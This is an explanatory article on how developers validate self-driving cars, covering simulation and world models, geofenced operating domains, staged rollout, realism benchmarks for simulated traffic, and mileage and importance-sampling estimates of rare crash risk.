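# Simulation, geofencing and staged validation as safety checks on self-driving vehicles

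## What gap do simulation, geofencing and staged validation have to close?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all of the driving, at least under stated conditions. This wording follows a notice in which the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020), asked for comment on how to oversee such systems. Driver assistance, by contrast, steers or brakes for a person who must still watch the road. During testing, an ADS usually has a safety driver, a trained person in the car who watches the system and can take over. (Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses the term "autonomous specialist".) A car is driverless when it operates on the road with no safety driver in it, whether or not it carries passengers.

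Before a company removes the safety driver, somebody has to judge how the car will behave in situations nobody has yet watched it handle. Testing can never cover every situation the car will meet in service. Simulation, geofencing and staged validation are all meant to narrow that gap.

Driverless services have grown to thousands of vehicles since 2020, when NHTSA found two companies with Californian permits for driverless testing. Waymo had 4,488 vehicles at the end of November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. It gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 US markets, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). The Chinese company Baidu (2026) counted 30 cities for its Apollo Go service in October, though these seem to include places such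 as London where the cars are still being tested. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to its results announcement, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars in mid-November, but Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) points out that registration does not mean a car is carrying riders.

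### The parts of an ADS

NHTSA divides the work of an ADS into sensing, perception, planning and control. When a car comes up behind a parked delivery van, its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw readings many times a second. Perception software turns the readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, such as a stationary van 30 metres ahead and a cyclist just short of it moving at 5 metres per second. Localisation software estimates the car's own position. Prediction software then estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. It might predict that the cyclist will swing out round the van. NHTSA does not list prediction separately, but many developers build it as a separate component. Planning software picks a path and a speed based on these predictions, in this case probably slowing down to let the cyclist go first,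 and control software converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

Engineers write some of the driving software by hand and train the rest on data. Nobody can write down rules that pick out every pedestrian in a camera image, so developers train a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers, to do perception. They run many labelled images through the network and adjust the numbers until the outputs match the labels. They usually train prediction software similarly, on recordings of traffic. Companies differ in how they build planning software, and control is mostly conventional engineering.

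A chain of separate components like this is a modular design. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, contrasts it with end-to-end designs, which replace part or all of the chain with a learned mapping from sensor readings to driving decisions or commands. Tesla uses a network of this sort, trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. The difference matters to testers mainly when they diagnose a failure. If a modular car drives through a row of cones, an engineer can check whether the cones were on the list of detected objects. An end-to-end network may have no such list, so the tester has to judge more from how the car drove. Both designs face the difficulty that comes with learning from examples.

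### Distribution shift and the long tail

Suppose a developer trains a detector on photographs of traffic cones, most of them taken by day, with the cones in a neat line along the edge of a lane. The detector finds 99 per cent of the cones in test photographs held back from training. One night a road crew sets out cones in a loose arc across two lanes, some of them on their sides, with a work lamp behind them, and the detector misses half, without any malfunction in the software. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the 99 per cent measured only how well the detector found cones in photographs like those. A difference between the situations in a learned system's training and testing and those it meets in use is called distribution shift. Lambertenghi and colleagues use the closely related term "domain shift".

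A detector's overall miss rate is the average of its miss rates in each kind of scene, weighted by the share of cones that appear there. To take an invented example, if night-time arcs account for one cone in a thousand in the test set and the detector misses half of those, they add 0.05 percentage points to the measured miss rate, which nobody would notice. On a road where crews work every night, such arcs might account for a fifth of the cones, and the same detector's misses there would add ten percentage points. The shift can also cause planning errors. Even when perception finds every cone, the planning software may treat the lane behind them as open because its training data contained no comparable layout.

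Developers can prepare for a shift that they foresee. Quartz reported that Waymo, which plans to serve Denver, did training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York to ready its software for winter. Situations that nobody thought to prepare for are harder to handle, and there are many of them because ordinary things combine. Twenty features of a street scene, each either present or absent (rain, a child, a dead traffic light, a police officer), allow about a million combinations, most of which will seldom occur. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection and then something briefly hid the officer from view. Officers, hand signals and blocked views are each common. The collision led to a recall, the formal US process for remedying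 a safety defect, which for an ADS usually means a software update.

Engineers call such cases the long tail, after the shape of a graph that ranks situations by how often they occur, with a few tall bars on the left followed by a long, low strip. If there were 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring on average once in 10 million miles, a human driver could go a lifetime without meeting a particular kind, but one of them would turn up about every 1,000 miles. If a fleet tested for 10 million miles, each kind would have about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing (1/e, if the events are independent), so about 3,700 kinds would remain unseen. In service, the fleet would meet one of those 3,700 about every 2,700 miles.

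Encounters that sound rare add up over a large fleet's mileage. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). At that pace, the imaginary fleet would have about 12,000 encounters a quarter with kinds of situation absent from its testing. Most would presumably end harmlessly. Real tails are also messier than this example, with some kinds of situation so rare that no practical amount of driving would reveal them.

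### What leaves with the person in the driver's seat

In an ordinary car, the driver handles the long tail of rare situations even though nobody has listed them. She has never seen that particular arc of cones either, but she knows what road crews do and can work out what they want her to do. A safety driver brings the same general understanding to a car driven by an ADS. She can brake when the car heads for a closed lane, obey an officer whose signals the software has missed, or turn back at a flooded road. She won't catch every error, because people who watch a machine do well for hours tend to stop watching closely. Still, a software error that she could have corrected does harm only if she lapses at the same time.

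The safety driver is also a source of information. Each takeover marks a situation for engineers to investigate, and NHTSA included safety drivers' subjective feedback in what developers gather during the later part of road testing. When the driver's seat is empty, an error that a takeover would have stopped continues, and engineers get no new takeover records.

Companies replace her with two substitutes. A minimal risk manoeuvre is what the car does when it cannot continue, usually pulling over or stopping. Remote assistance means staff at a distance who respond to a car's requests for help or suggest a path without driving it continuously. The Californian data in Hubbard's article include 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, about one every 200 miles. Both substitutes generally depend on the ADS detecting that something is wrong, so a car whose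 software has classified a closed lane as open will neither pull over nor send a request. Stopping can also cause problems. Over the Fourth of July weekend, a group of Waymo cars in San Francisco sat in gridlock until their batteries ran out, according to Quartz.

### What each method does to the gap

Simulation widens the range of tested situations because engineers can repeat a rare or dangerous scene as often as they like and run many scenes in parallel at lower cost. Lambertenghi and colleagues observe that road testing exposes other road users to the failures testers are looking for. Much simulation testing is closed-loop, meaning that the system's own actions change what it senses next, so a car that brakes late ends up closer to the simulated pedestrian. Testers also need a pass mark for simulated conflicts, and one option is a human reference model, which represents how an attentive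 human driver would respond.

Developers use simulators to train driving software as well as to test it. In November 2026 Baidu launched Apollo World, which by the company's own account can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, about what a test car with a safety driver covers in three years. Pony AI trains its software in simulated traffic by reinforcement learning (repeated attempts, with adjustments according to the outcome). Its management made a strong claim to investors, that only this method can get past the limits of human driving data and solve the long tail of rare situations. Distance is a poor measure of what a simulator adds, since engineers would learn almost nothing from 100,000 kilometres of quiet ring road, and a person or program still has to think of scenarios such as the hidden officer. Results can also differ between a simulated test and the same test on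 the road, which is known as the simulation-to-reality gap. If the simulated test is easier, passing it gives false confidence.

Geofencing instead limits the situations the car will meet. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions its developers designed it for, such as places, road types, speeds, weather and hours. The geofence is the geographic part of the ODD, a mapped boundary or set of roads outside which the car will not drive itself. If the geofence leaves out freeways, the car never has to deal with a closed freeway lane, so nobody has to show that it can handle one.

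Geofencing limits the size of the service, so companies keep expanding the boundary. Waymo opened in Nashville in April 2026 with about 60 square miles, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that at the end of October the company was adding nearly 250 square miles in five metropolitan areas within a week. In Guangzhou, Pony AI has joined two zones into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres. Each expansion reopens some of the gap, because the new streets bring junctions and traffic habits that earlier testing may not have covered. A geofence also controls only where the car drives, so the car can still meet changed conditions inside the boundary, such as cones that a road crew puts out overnight.

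Staged validation tests a vehicle in steps, each with more exposure and less human backup, with a decision before each step on whether to proceed. It measures the remaining gap while a human can still intervene. As NHTSA describes it, developers usually begin with simulation and closed tracks, then move to early road testing with safety drivers on board and frequent software changes. They next drive more widely within the intended ODD to build statistical confidence in a more settled version, and only then deploy it, perhaps in a limited way. They keep using the earlier methods throughout, since engineers often replay odd events from the road in the simulator or on the track.

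Waymo and Pony AI both introduced their services in stages in 2026. Waymo began driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. In San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, it let its own employees ride in driverless cars before the public, and San Diego opened to passengers on 1 September. Pony AI started a ride-hailing service in Zagreb in April and moved to driverless trial rides for invited passengers in September. Companies can also reverse these steps. Waymo took its driverless cars off all US freeways in November, after California had barred them from its own, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports that freeway testing with specialists on board continues.

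Fatal crashes are too rare for a stage of validation to measure their rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues estimate that demonstrating a human-like fatality rate would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving. A company that wants to go driverless sooner has to argue from other evidence, such as simulator pass rates, a map and a log of takeovers. It brings this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for surface streets in Phoenix lends little support to freeway driving, or to winter driving in Denver, until somebody adds evidence for those conditions. Even on the same streets, a change to the software may require fresh evidence.

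## How does a simulator test a driving system?

A simulator presents a traffic scene to the driving software, the software sets the steering and braking, and the simulator calculates how the scene looks a fraction of a second later. This loop repeats for some seconds of simulated driving, and then testers score what happened.

### One test from start to score

To simulate a cut-in, an engineer chooses the stretch of road and the weather, then places the road users. In one example, set on a three-lane road in daylight, the car under test is in the middle lane at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). A van travelling at 17 metres per second is about to move into its lane 12 metres ahead, and another car follows behind.

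The simulator then has to supply the software's input. To test a whole ADS, it generates the images and lidar points that the car's sensors would produce at that moment. To test only prediction and planning, it can supply a list of objects with their positions and speeds, which takes far less computing. This shortcut skips perception, so the test can't reveal that a detector misses cones at night.

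The software returns steering and braking commands. A vehicle model (equations for the car's mass, tyres and brakes) converts them into movement, and the simulator also moves the van and the following car. If each cycle covers a tenth of a second and no vehicle has braked yet, the car advances 2 metres and the van 1.7, so the gap shrinks to 11.7 metres. The simulator then generates sensor readings for the new positions and the cycle starts again, running eighty times for eight seconds of driving.

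Testers then judge the run by checking for a collision and, usually, for near misses. They identify near misses with measures such as time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed (4 seconds at the start of this scene). They also check how hard the car braked and whether it left the road. They have to measure progress too, because a car could avoid most collisions by staying still.

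*Making the World React Realistically* (2026) describes such a set-up. It used 288 difficult scenes from 89 recorded drives, and each scene lasted 12 half-second steps. The simulator produced images for eight cameras, but the planner used only the front one. The researchers wanted to compare ways of simulating traffic, so they kept the planner the same. A company checking a new software release would instead keep the simulator the same and change the driving software.

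Testers can also replace simulated parts with real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish software-in-the-loop testing, where only the driving software is real, from hardware-in-the-loop testing, where a physical control unit receives simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car responds to surroundings that are partly or wholly virtual. Two set-ups with the same name may simulate different things.

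### Why replay breaks down

The easiest scene to simulate is one the company has already recorded. In log replay, the simulator plays back a past drive, and engineers check how a new version of the software interprets it. Replay works well for testing perception, because the car's next move doesn't affect whether a detector finds a pedestrian in a recorded image.

Replay works badly once the car acts differently from the recording. Suppose the recorded car braked late for the van, with the follower 6 metres behind. The new software brakes sooner, and three seconds later the car is 8 metres further back than in the recording. The replayed follower keeps to its recorded path and hits the car, even though the new software may have done nothing wrong. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, call this growing difference "pose divergence" and observe that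 replayed road users seem much more aggressive than real ones, because they never deviate from their route. The recorded images no longer fit either, since they show the road from the car's old position.

Replay can also hide weaknesses. If the software's choices never move the car, every prediction starts from the recorded car's position and speed, so early errors can't grow. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared a camera-based planner with two baselines that had no camera input, first on recorded moments and then in closed loop. The camera-based planner's lead grew substantially in closed loop, even over the same short period. After the first step, each planner had to continue from where its own decisions had put it, without receiving the recorded car's true state.

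A closed-loop test isn't necessarily demanding, though. In another benchmark from the same work, with episodes of up to 56 seconds, a planner that relied on memory could compete with camera-based ones as long as it had little interaction with moving traffic. Such a test would be a poor measure of how well a planner tracks other drivers.

### Simulated road users that react

A simulator can use a rule to control how the follower in the cut-in scene responds. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula in traffic research, sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car in front and how fast that gap is closing. Such rules need little computation and are easy to inspect, but Montali and colleagues found rule-based road users too accommodating, because they make room for almost anything the tested car does.

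Most recent research trains simulated road users to imitate recorded traffic. One common design breaks movement into short pieces and predicts each piece from the ones before, much as a language model predicts the next word. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) explain in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that the main difficulty is that errors build up. A small error puts a simulated car in a slightly unusual position, which makes its next prediction a little worse. Developers counter this by also training the model on movements it has generated itself, steering it back towards the recorded path.

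Imitation from tracks of moving boxes has another weakness, because the tracks may not show what a driver is responding to. When a driver slows at a blind junction because of a wall or a parked lorry, the tracks may show only that she slowed. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) added a model trained on raw lidar data that predicts which parts of the scene will be occupied. In heavily obstructed scenes, simulated road users trained on tracks alone had a collision rate of 58 per cent. Feeding lidar data directly into the traffic model reduced the rate to 43 per cent, and the AutoWorld design reduced it to 15 per cent.

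Those collisions matter when testing a driving system, because a simulated driver who wrongly drives into the tested car produces a false alarm. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also let an outside planner drive one car while AutoWorld controlled the rest. The planner's car and other road users collided in 10 per cent of cases with a rule-based planner and 13 per cent with a learned one, compared with 35 and 38 per cent under an earlier traffic model called Nexus. These rates don't show who was to blame, so a tester who counted every collision against the planner would also be measuring the simulator.

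### How researchers score realism

The best-known public benchmark is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, an entrant's model receives a map and one second of recorded movement. It must produce 32 alternative eight-second continuations for all the cars, pedestrians and cyclists present. Entrants submit only these movements, not simulated sensor data, though their models may use recorded lidar data as input.

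The traffic model has to be separable from the driving system. In simplified notation, entrants must generate each continuation as

p(car, traffic | c) = ∏ₜ π(carₜ | past, c) × q(trafficₜ | past, c)

where c is the map and the initial second, π drives the autonomous car, and q moves everybody else. At each step t, both parts can use everything that has happened so far, but neither has access to the other's current move. Testers could therefore put a new release of the driving software in place of π and leave q alone.

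Scoring is awkward because the recording contains only one of the many things that could have happened. The organisers use the 32 simulated continuations to estimate how probable the recorded one is. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at between 9 and 10 metres per second at some moment. If 16 of the 32 simulated versions were in that band, the recorded speed gets a likelihood of about 1/2, and if only one was, about 1/32. The organisers do the same for acceleration and turning, for collisions and distances to other road users, and for behaviour such as leaving the road or running a red light. A weighted mean of the results gives a realism score between 0 and 1.

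Waymo is not running a formal contest in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives reference points at both ends of the scale, and the table shows recent results between them.

| Simulated road users | Realism score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| All keep a constant velocity | 0.3985 | Lu and colleagues |
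| CNeVA, whose driving style testers can adjust | 0.7145 | Lu and colleagues |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | Pei and colleagues |
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | Pourkeshavarz and colleagues |
| The recorded continuation itself | 0.8330 | Lu and colleagues |

The practical ceiling is therefore nearer 0.83 than 1, and the best models score about nine-tenths of the way from the floor to that ceiling. Six of the top systems in the AutoWorld comparison scored between 0.7846 and 0.7865, a difference too small to justify choosing one over another as a test environment. The traffic simulator SUMO, which uses simple rules, also did fairly well, scoring 0.653 on the 2024 version of the metrics, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

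A high realism score also doesn't mean the simulated drivers are safe. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a model trained on 52 days of human driving had the best realism score, 0.755, but a worse collision rate than models that learned mainly by driving against copies of themselves. The score measures resemblance to recorded traffic, most of which is uneventful, so a traffic model could score well but still simulate poorly the rare, reckless manoeuvres that safety testers most want to see.

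### Three ways to produce sensor data

A test of the whole ADS also needs images and lidar returns. Simulators such as CARLA generate these with a game engine. Artists and programs build a three-dimensional world, and software calculates what a camera or lidar at a given point would register. The tester knows exactly where every object is and can move any of them. As Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, the results depend on how well the world and the sensor are modelled. A lane marking that is too clean, or a lidar model that ignores spray from wet tyres, makes the test less realistic.

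Neural reconstruction builds a simulated scene from recordings of a real drive. One popular technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of small, soft-edged blobs of colour and adjusts them until the rendered views match the recorded ones. Software can then render the street from nearby positions that the cameras never occupied. The copy is convincing, but it covers only the parts of the street that the sensors recorded. If the tested car turns down an unrecorded alley or pulls out far enough to reveal the space behind a parked lorry, the reconstruction has no data for that area and the image becomes badly distorted.

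A generative world model is a neural network that produces the next moment of sensor data from the previous ones and from instructions such as the car's latest steering. It has learned from large amounts of video what streets generally look like, so it can fill in a plausible version of the alley, which may differ from the real one. It can also create a scene with no recorded original.

Realistic-looking output is weak evidence that any of these methods works well. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), a survey, scores the realism of generated video separately from closed-loop planning and safety, and advises against judging a driving model on realism alone. For example, a slightly blurred building may not affect the planner, but a brake light that fails to come on could change the outcome.

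### The Waymo World Model and Wayve's GAIA

Waymo announced its world model on 6 February 2026. The company built it by giving further training for driving to Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo argues that most companies in the industry train simulators only on their own road data, which limits the simulators to situations their fleets have already met. Genie 3 had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. The further training transfers that knowledge to lidar data matched to Waymo's sensors, so the model generates both camera images and a three-dimensional cloud of lidar points for the same scene.

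Engineers can control it in three ways:

- Driving actions determine how the tested car moves. An engineer can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and ask whether it could safely have gone first. Waymo says the picture holds together even on a completely new route, where Gaussian splats would break down.
- Scene layout sets the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users, so an engineer can add a cyclist or change a junction.
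- Language changes the time of day or the weather, or produces a whole scene from a written description. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a tyrannosaur.

The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there. Waymo considers this the model's most realistic mode because the scene comes from real footage. The model still has to infer the lidar data, because a dashcam doesn't measure distance.

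Long scenes are hard for models of this type because the computation required grows as the simulation continues, and the images tend to degrade. Negotiating a narrow lane with an oncoming driver can take much longer than a sudden cut-in, so Waymo built a more efficient variant for such cases. Its examples include passing a stopped vehicle among fast freeway traffic and waiting for an SUV to finish a U-turn. In another demonstration, a simulation follows a real encounter with a wrong-way driver, then switches to images that the efficient variant generates in real time. Waymo says the variant dramatically reduces computation but gives no figure.

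The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement came without benchmark results or independent evaluation. The videos show that the model can generate a tornado, but they don't establish that a car that copes with it would cope with a real one. In TTNews's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), a spokeswoman said the model "can simulate virtually any scene", but declined to say whether Waymo had simulated stopped school buses or mass power outages, both of which had already caused the company trouble on the road.

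The British developer Wayve has been working on world models for longer. Its GAIA-1 of 2023 had 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from about 4,700 hours of the company's driving in the UK, according to The Engineer's *Wayve announces first generative AI model for autonomous driving* (2023). It took video, text and driving actions as inputs, so it already had two of Waymo's three kinds of control in some form. GAIA-3 followed in December 2025. *Wayve*, a technical profile on a personal website, puts it at 15 billion parameters. The change in stated purpose is more telling than the change in size. Wayve presented GAIA-1 largely as a way for driving models to learn how the world works, but James (2025), in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reported the new version as a tool for validation. Validation requires a more accurate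 world model, since a scene can be useful for practice without being accurate enough to count as evidence.

### Where the scenarios come from

Driving logs are the most natural source of test scenarios, since they record real events and a fleet adds new ones daily. They contain few serious crashes, however, so crash reports help fill the gap. An engineer reconstructs the road and the sequence of events from the report, then replaces one of the vehicles with the ADS. Reports seldom give second-by-second speeds, so every reconstruction involves some guesswork.

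An engineer can turn one recorded scene into many tests by varying its parameters. In a cut-in, for example, the engineer might vary the two cars' shared speed (30 to 120 kilometres an hour, in steps of 10), the gap between them when the other car enters the lane (3 to 30 metres, in steps of 3) and the rate at which that car then brakes to a stop (0.8 to 8 metres per second squared, in steps of 0.8). Ten values of each give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tests.

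Suppose the tested car always brakes at 8 metres per second squared, starting half a second after the other car starts braking. It crashes in 57 of the 1,000 tests. All 57 involve the three hardest braking rates and gaps of 15 metres or less. The engineer learns little from the 700 tests with gentler braking, which all end without contact, so she would do better to run more tests close to the boundary between crashing and stopping in time. The 57 crashes don't imply a crash rate of 5.7 per cent, because the grid gives a violent cut-in at 3 metres the same weight as a mild one at 30. Estimating a rate would require knowing how often each occurs. Some of the crashes aren't software faults, because an attentive human would have crashed too. A human reference model helps identify these cases.

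Grids also grow quickly. Adding ten levels of road grip and ten positions for a following car would turn 1,000 tests into 100,000. Adversarial search avoids running them all by looking for failures directly. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one simulated road user towards a collision with the planner's car, while discouraging other collisions and departures from the road. The chosen road user hit its target in 42 per cent of cases, and the rate of unintended collisions was 7 per cent. With Nexus, the same method gave rates of 36 per cent and 24 per cent respectively. These percentages measure how well the search causes crashes. A tester still has to decide whether a competent driver could have avoided each crash and whether a real person would ever drive as the chosen road user did.

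Other tools let engineers describe the behaviour they want. *ECoSim* (2026) accepts a sketched path or a written instruction for individual road users. Such tools can produce unintended behaviour. Lu and colleagues built a traffic model with a control for speed, where a higher setting penalises fast movement. An early version responded by slowing 76 per cent of the steered road users almost to a standstill. The final version kept them at about 95 per cent of their recorded speed, yet the early version appeared six times as responsive on the control's own measure. An engineer who wanted calm traffic and checked only that measure would have tested her car in mostly near-stationary traffic.

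### When one simulator both trains and tests

Developers train and evaluate driving software on the same kinds of scene, but the requirements differ. In training, the outcome of each run changes the software. Variety and speed matter most, and a developer may include far more near-crashes than any road would produce. In evaluation, the software stays fixed and the outcome of each run is evidence about how it drives, so the scenes have to represent the road, or at least differ from it in known ways.

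Using the same simulator for training and testing can hide the simulator's errors. Suppose its road users are too accommodating, like the rule-based ones Montali and colleagues describe. Software that learns by trial and error in this traffic will learn to push into small gaps, because other road users always make room. It will then pass tests on thousands of new scenes in the same simulator for the same reason, even though some drivers on a real freeway won't make room. Keeping the test scenes separate from the training scenes prevents the software from memorising answers, but it doesn't correct an error that is present in every scene.

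In a milder case, Pei and colleagues used the challenge's realism score as the reward in one stage of training SMART-R1, which then ranked first on that score. This was legitimate in a contest, and they added a final round of imitation to keep the model close to recorded behaviour. But once developers have trained on a measure, a high score is less informative about anything the measure leaves out. One remedy is to test in simulated traffic that was built differently. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) ran five planners against four kinds of simulated road user, including rule-based and learned ones. A planner that does well against only one kind has probably adapted to how that kind behaves.

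Waymo links its driving and testing tools unusually closely. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three components that all draw on one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model. The Driver controls the car, the Simulator provides closed-loop scenes for training and testing the Driver, and the Critic evaluates the Driver's performance and identifies where it should improve. *Waymo AI*, an outside engineer's summary, compares the arrangement to reinforcement learning, with the Simulator as the environment and the Critic as the source of reward. It adds that the versions in use are smaller models that learned from larger ones.

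Improving the shared foundation model can improve the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic together. If the model gets better at recognising what a cyclist's glance over the shoulder means, the Driver can respond to the glance, the Simulator can generate cyclists who glance, and the Critic can mark the Driver down for ignoring one. A weakness in the model could also affect all three. If it represents a police officer's hand signal poorly, the Driver may ignore the signal, the Simulator may seldom generate it correctly, and the Critic may fail to flag the error. This risk is an inference from the design, and Waymo hasn't published data showing how often it happens.

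Waymo does have checks outside the shared model. The outside summary mentions a separate validator that checks the safety of the Driver's output in the car, and its writer presumes this validator is not a learned model. The company told TTNews that simulation is only one of the ways it validates safety, and in December 2025 it said there was "no substitute" for its experience driving on real roads. In August, Waymo (2026) also argued that driving, simulation and evaluation need to develop under a common system of safety governance. Governance can require a test, but a shared blind spot will show up only if some of the evidence comes from outside the shared model, such as from a physical track, a simulator that another team built, or the road.

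## How can the risk of a crash too rare to observe be estimated?

Fatal crashes are too rare for a developer to measure how safe its software is by driving and counting them, so engineers use indirect methods. They can simulate dangerous encounters far more often than they occur on the road, then correct for the difference in frequency to estimate a crash rate. They can also test whether the software does at least as well as an attentive human in the same conflicts, which gives a pass or fail.

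### How many miles it would take

Suppose a car has a fixed chance r of a death in every mile it drives. The chance that it covers n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). A tester with a clean record wants to rule out a rate as high as r. She can do so with confidence C once a car that bad would have only a 1 − C chance of staying clean for so long. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C gives

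n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Kalra and Paddock worked this out for American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research institute RAND. Human driving led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so r is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, and dividing it by r gives an n of about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

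That distance assumes no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would show only that the car is probably no worse than a human driver. If the car is actually 20 per cent safer, Kalra and Paddock estimate that it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to give the tester an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95 per cent confidence. If it is only 5 per cent safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. These figures are still optimistic because they treat the human fatality rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

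Less serious harms are easier to measure because they happen more often. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the same formula requires 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, though, which makes the human rates uncertain. A car that rarely has minor crashes could also still have a rare fault that causes a fatal one.

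Large fleets can now drive some of these distances in a practical time. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would cover 275 million miles in about two years, though 11 billion would still take about 85. But a company can drive that far only with a service already on the road, so these miles can't inform its first decision to remove the safety driver.

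Testing before approval covers far fewer miles. Some regulators, including California's, set a minimum test mileage. At the human death rate, 50,000 miles would yield about 0.0005 expected deaths (50,000 × 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A car a hundred times as deadly as a human driver would still have about a 95 per cent chance of completing those miles without a death. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash of any kind would rule out only crash rates above roughly one per 17,000 miles, while human drivers have a reported crash about every 530,000 miles. A 50,000-mile minimum screens for gross faults, such as software that misreads a common type of junction every few thousand miles.

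During testing, safety drivers also prevent many crashes that would otherwise be recorded, so Waymo simulated what would have happened if they had not taken over. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), engineers start the driving software from the car's position and speed just before the takeover, feed it the recorded sensor data and let it drive on. They then check whether the car's simulated path overlaps with any other road user's recorded path. Because replayed road users can't react, engineers also simulate the other party's response where necessary. The method gives engineers more events to study, but deaths are still too rare for it to measure their rate.

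### Why a new release weakens old evidence

The formula holds only if r stays the same for all n miles, but developers change the software throughout testing. A company might drive its 275 million miles on 50 successive releases, 5.5 million miles on each, without a death. If it cannot assume that the releases drive alike, only the last 5.5 million miles count towards the release that will carry passengers. Those miles rule out only rates above about 54 deaths per 100 million miles, 50 times the human rate.

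In practice, miles driven on earlier software still provide some evidence about a new release. A change to how the car handles roundabouts probably doesn't affect its response to another vehicle cutting in, and an engineer who wrote that code by hand can explain why. This is harder to argue for a neural network, because retraining can change all of its adjustable numbers at once. A release that does better on average may do worse in some rare cases, which earlier driving barely sampled. Rerunning a fixed set of simulated tests on every release helps to the extent that the set includes the cases that matter.

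### The curse of rarity

Driving the miles in a simulator doesn't remove the difficulty, because ordinary traffic is just as uneventful there. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call the underlying problem the curse of rarity. A driving scene has too many variables to check every combination, and so few combinations are dangerous that random sampling almost never finds one. They argue that discussion of the long tail misses this, because rarity and complexity together matter more than the shape of the distribution.

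The rarity of dangerous events affects training as well as testing. A neural network learns by averaging many small corrections, one from each example. If one example in a million contains danger, the other 999,999 add mostly noise to what the network learns about danger. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of the averaged correction is then at least a million times what it would be if the network used only the dangerous examples. Standard methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The problem also gets worse as the car gets safer, because it produces fewer dangerous examples to learn from.

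They see three approaches, which developers can combine: collecting or generating more data on rare events, building models that reason better from little data, and designing cars that get into fewer critical situations. For measuring risk, most work has focused on generating rare events deliberately.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the true probability of a crash is p = 1 in a million per encounter. A tester who simulates n ordinary encounters and counts crashes gets an estimate with a relative standard error of about 1/√(np). To reduce this error to 10 per cent, she needs np = 100, or 100 expected crashes in 100 million runs. At one second of computing per run, that takes more than three years on a single machine.

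Importance sampling gets there sooner by making dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and giving each resulting crash less weight. Let x stand for everything that varies in an encounter. P(x) is its probability in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ [1 if run i ends in a crash, otherwise 0] × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If the simulator produces a manoeuvre 10,000 times as often as real drivers do, each crash that follows from it counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. On average, the resulting estimate equals the true crash probability p, provided that the simulator's distribution q gives a nonzero probability to every encounter that could end in a crash.

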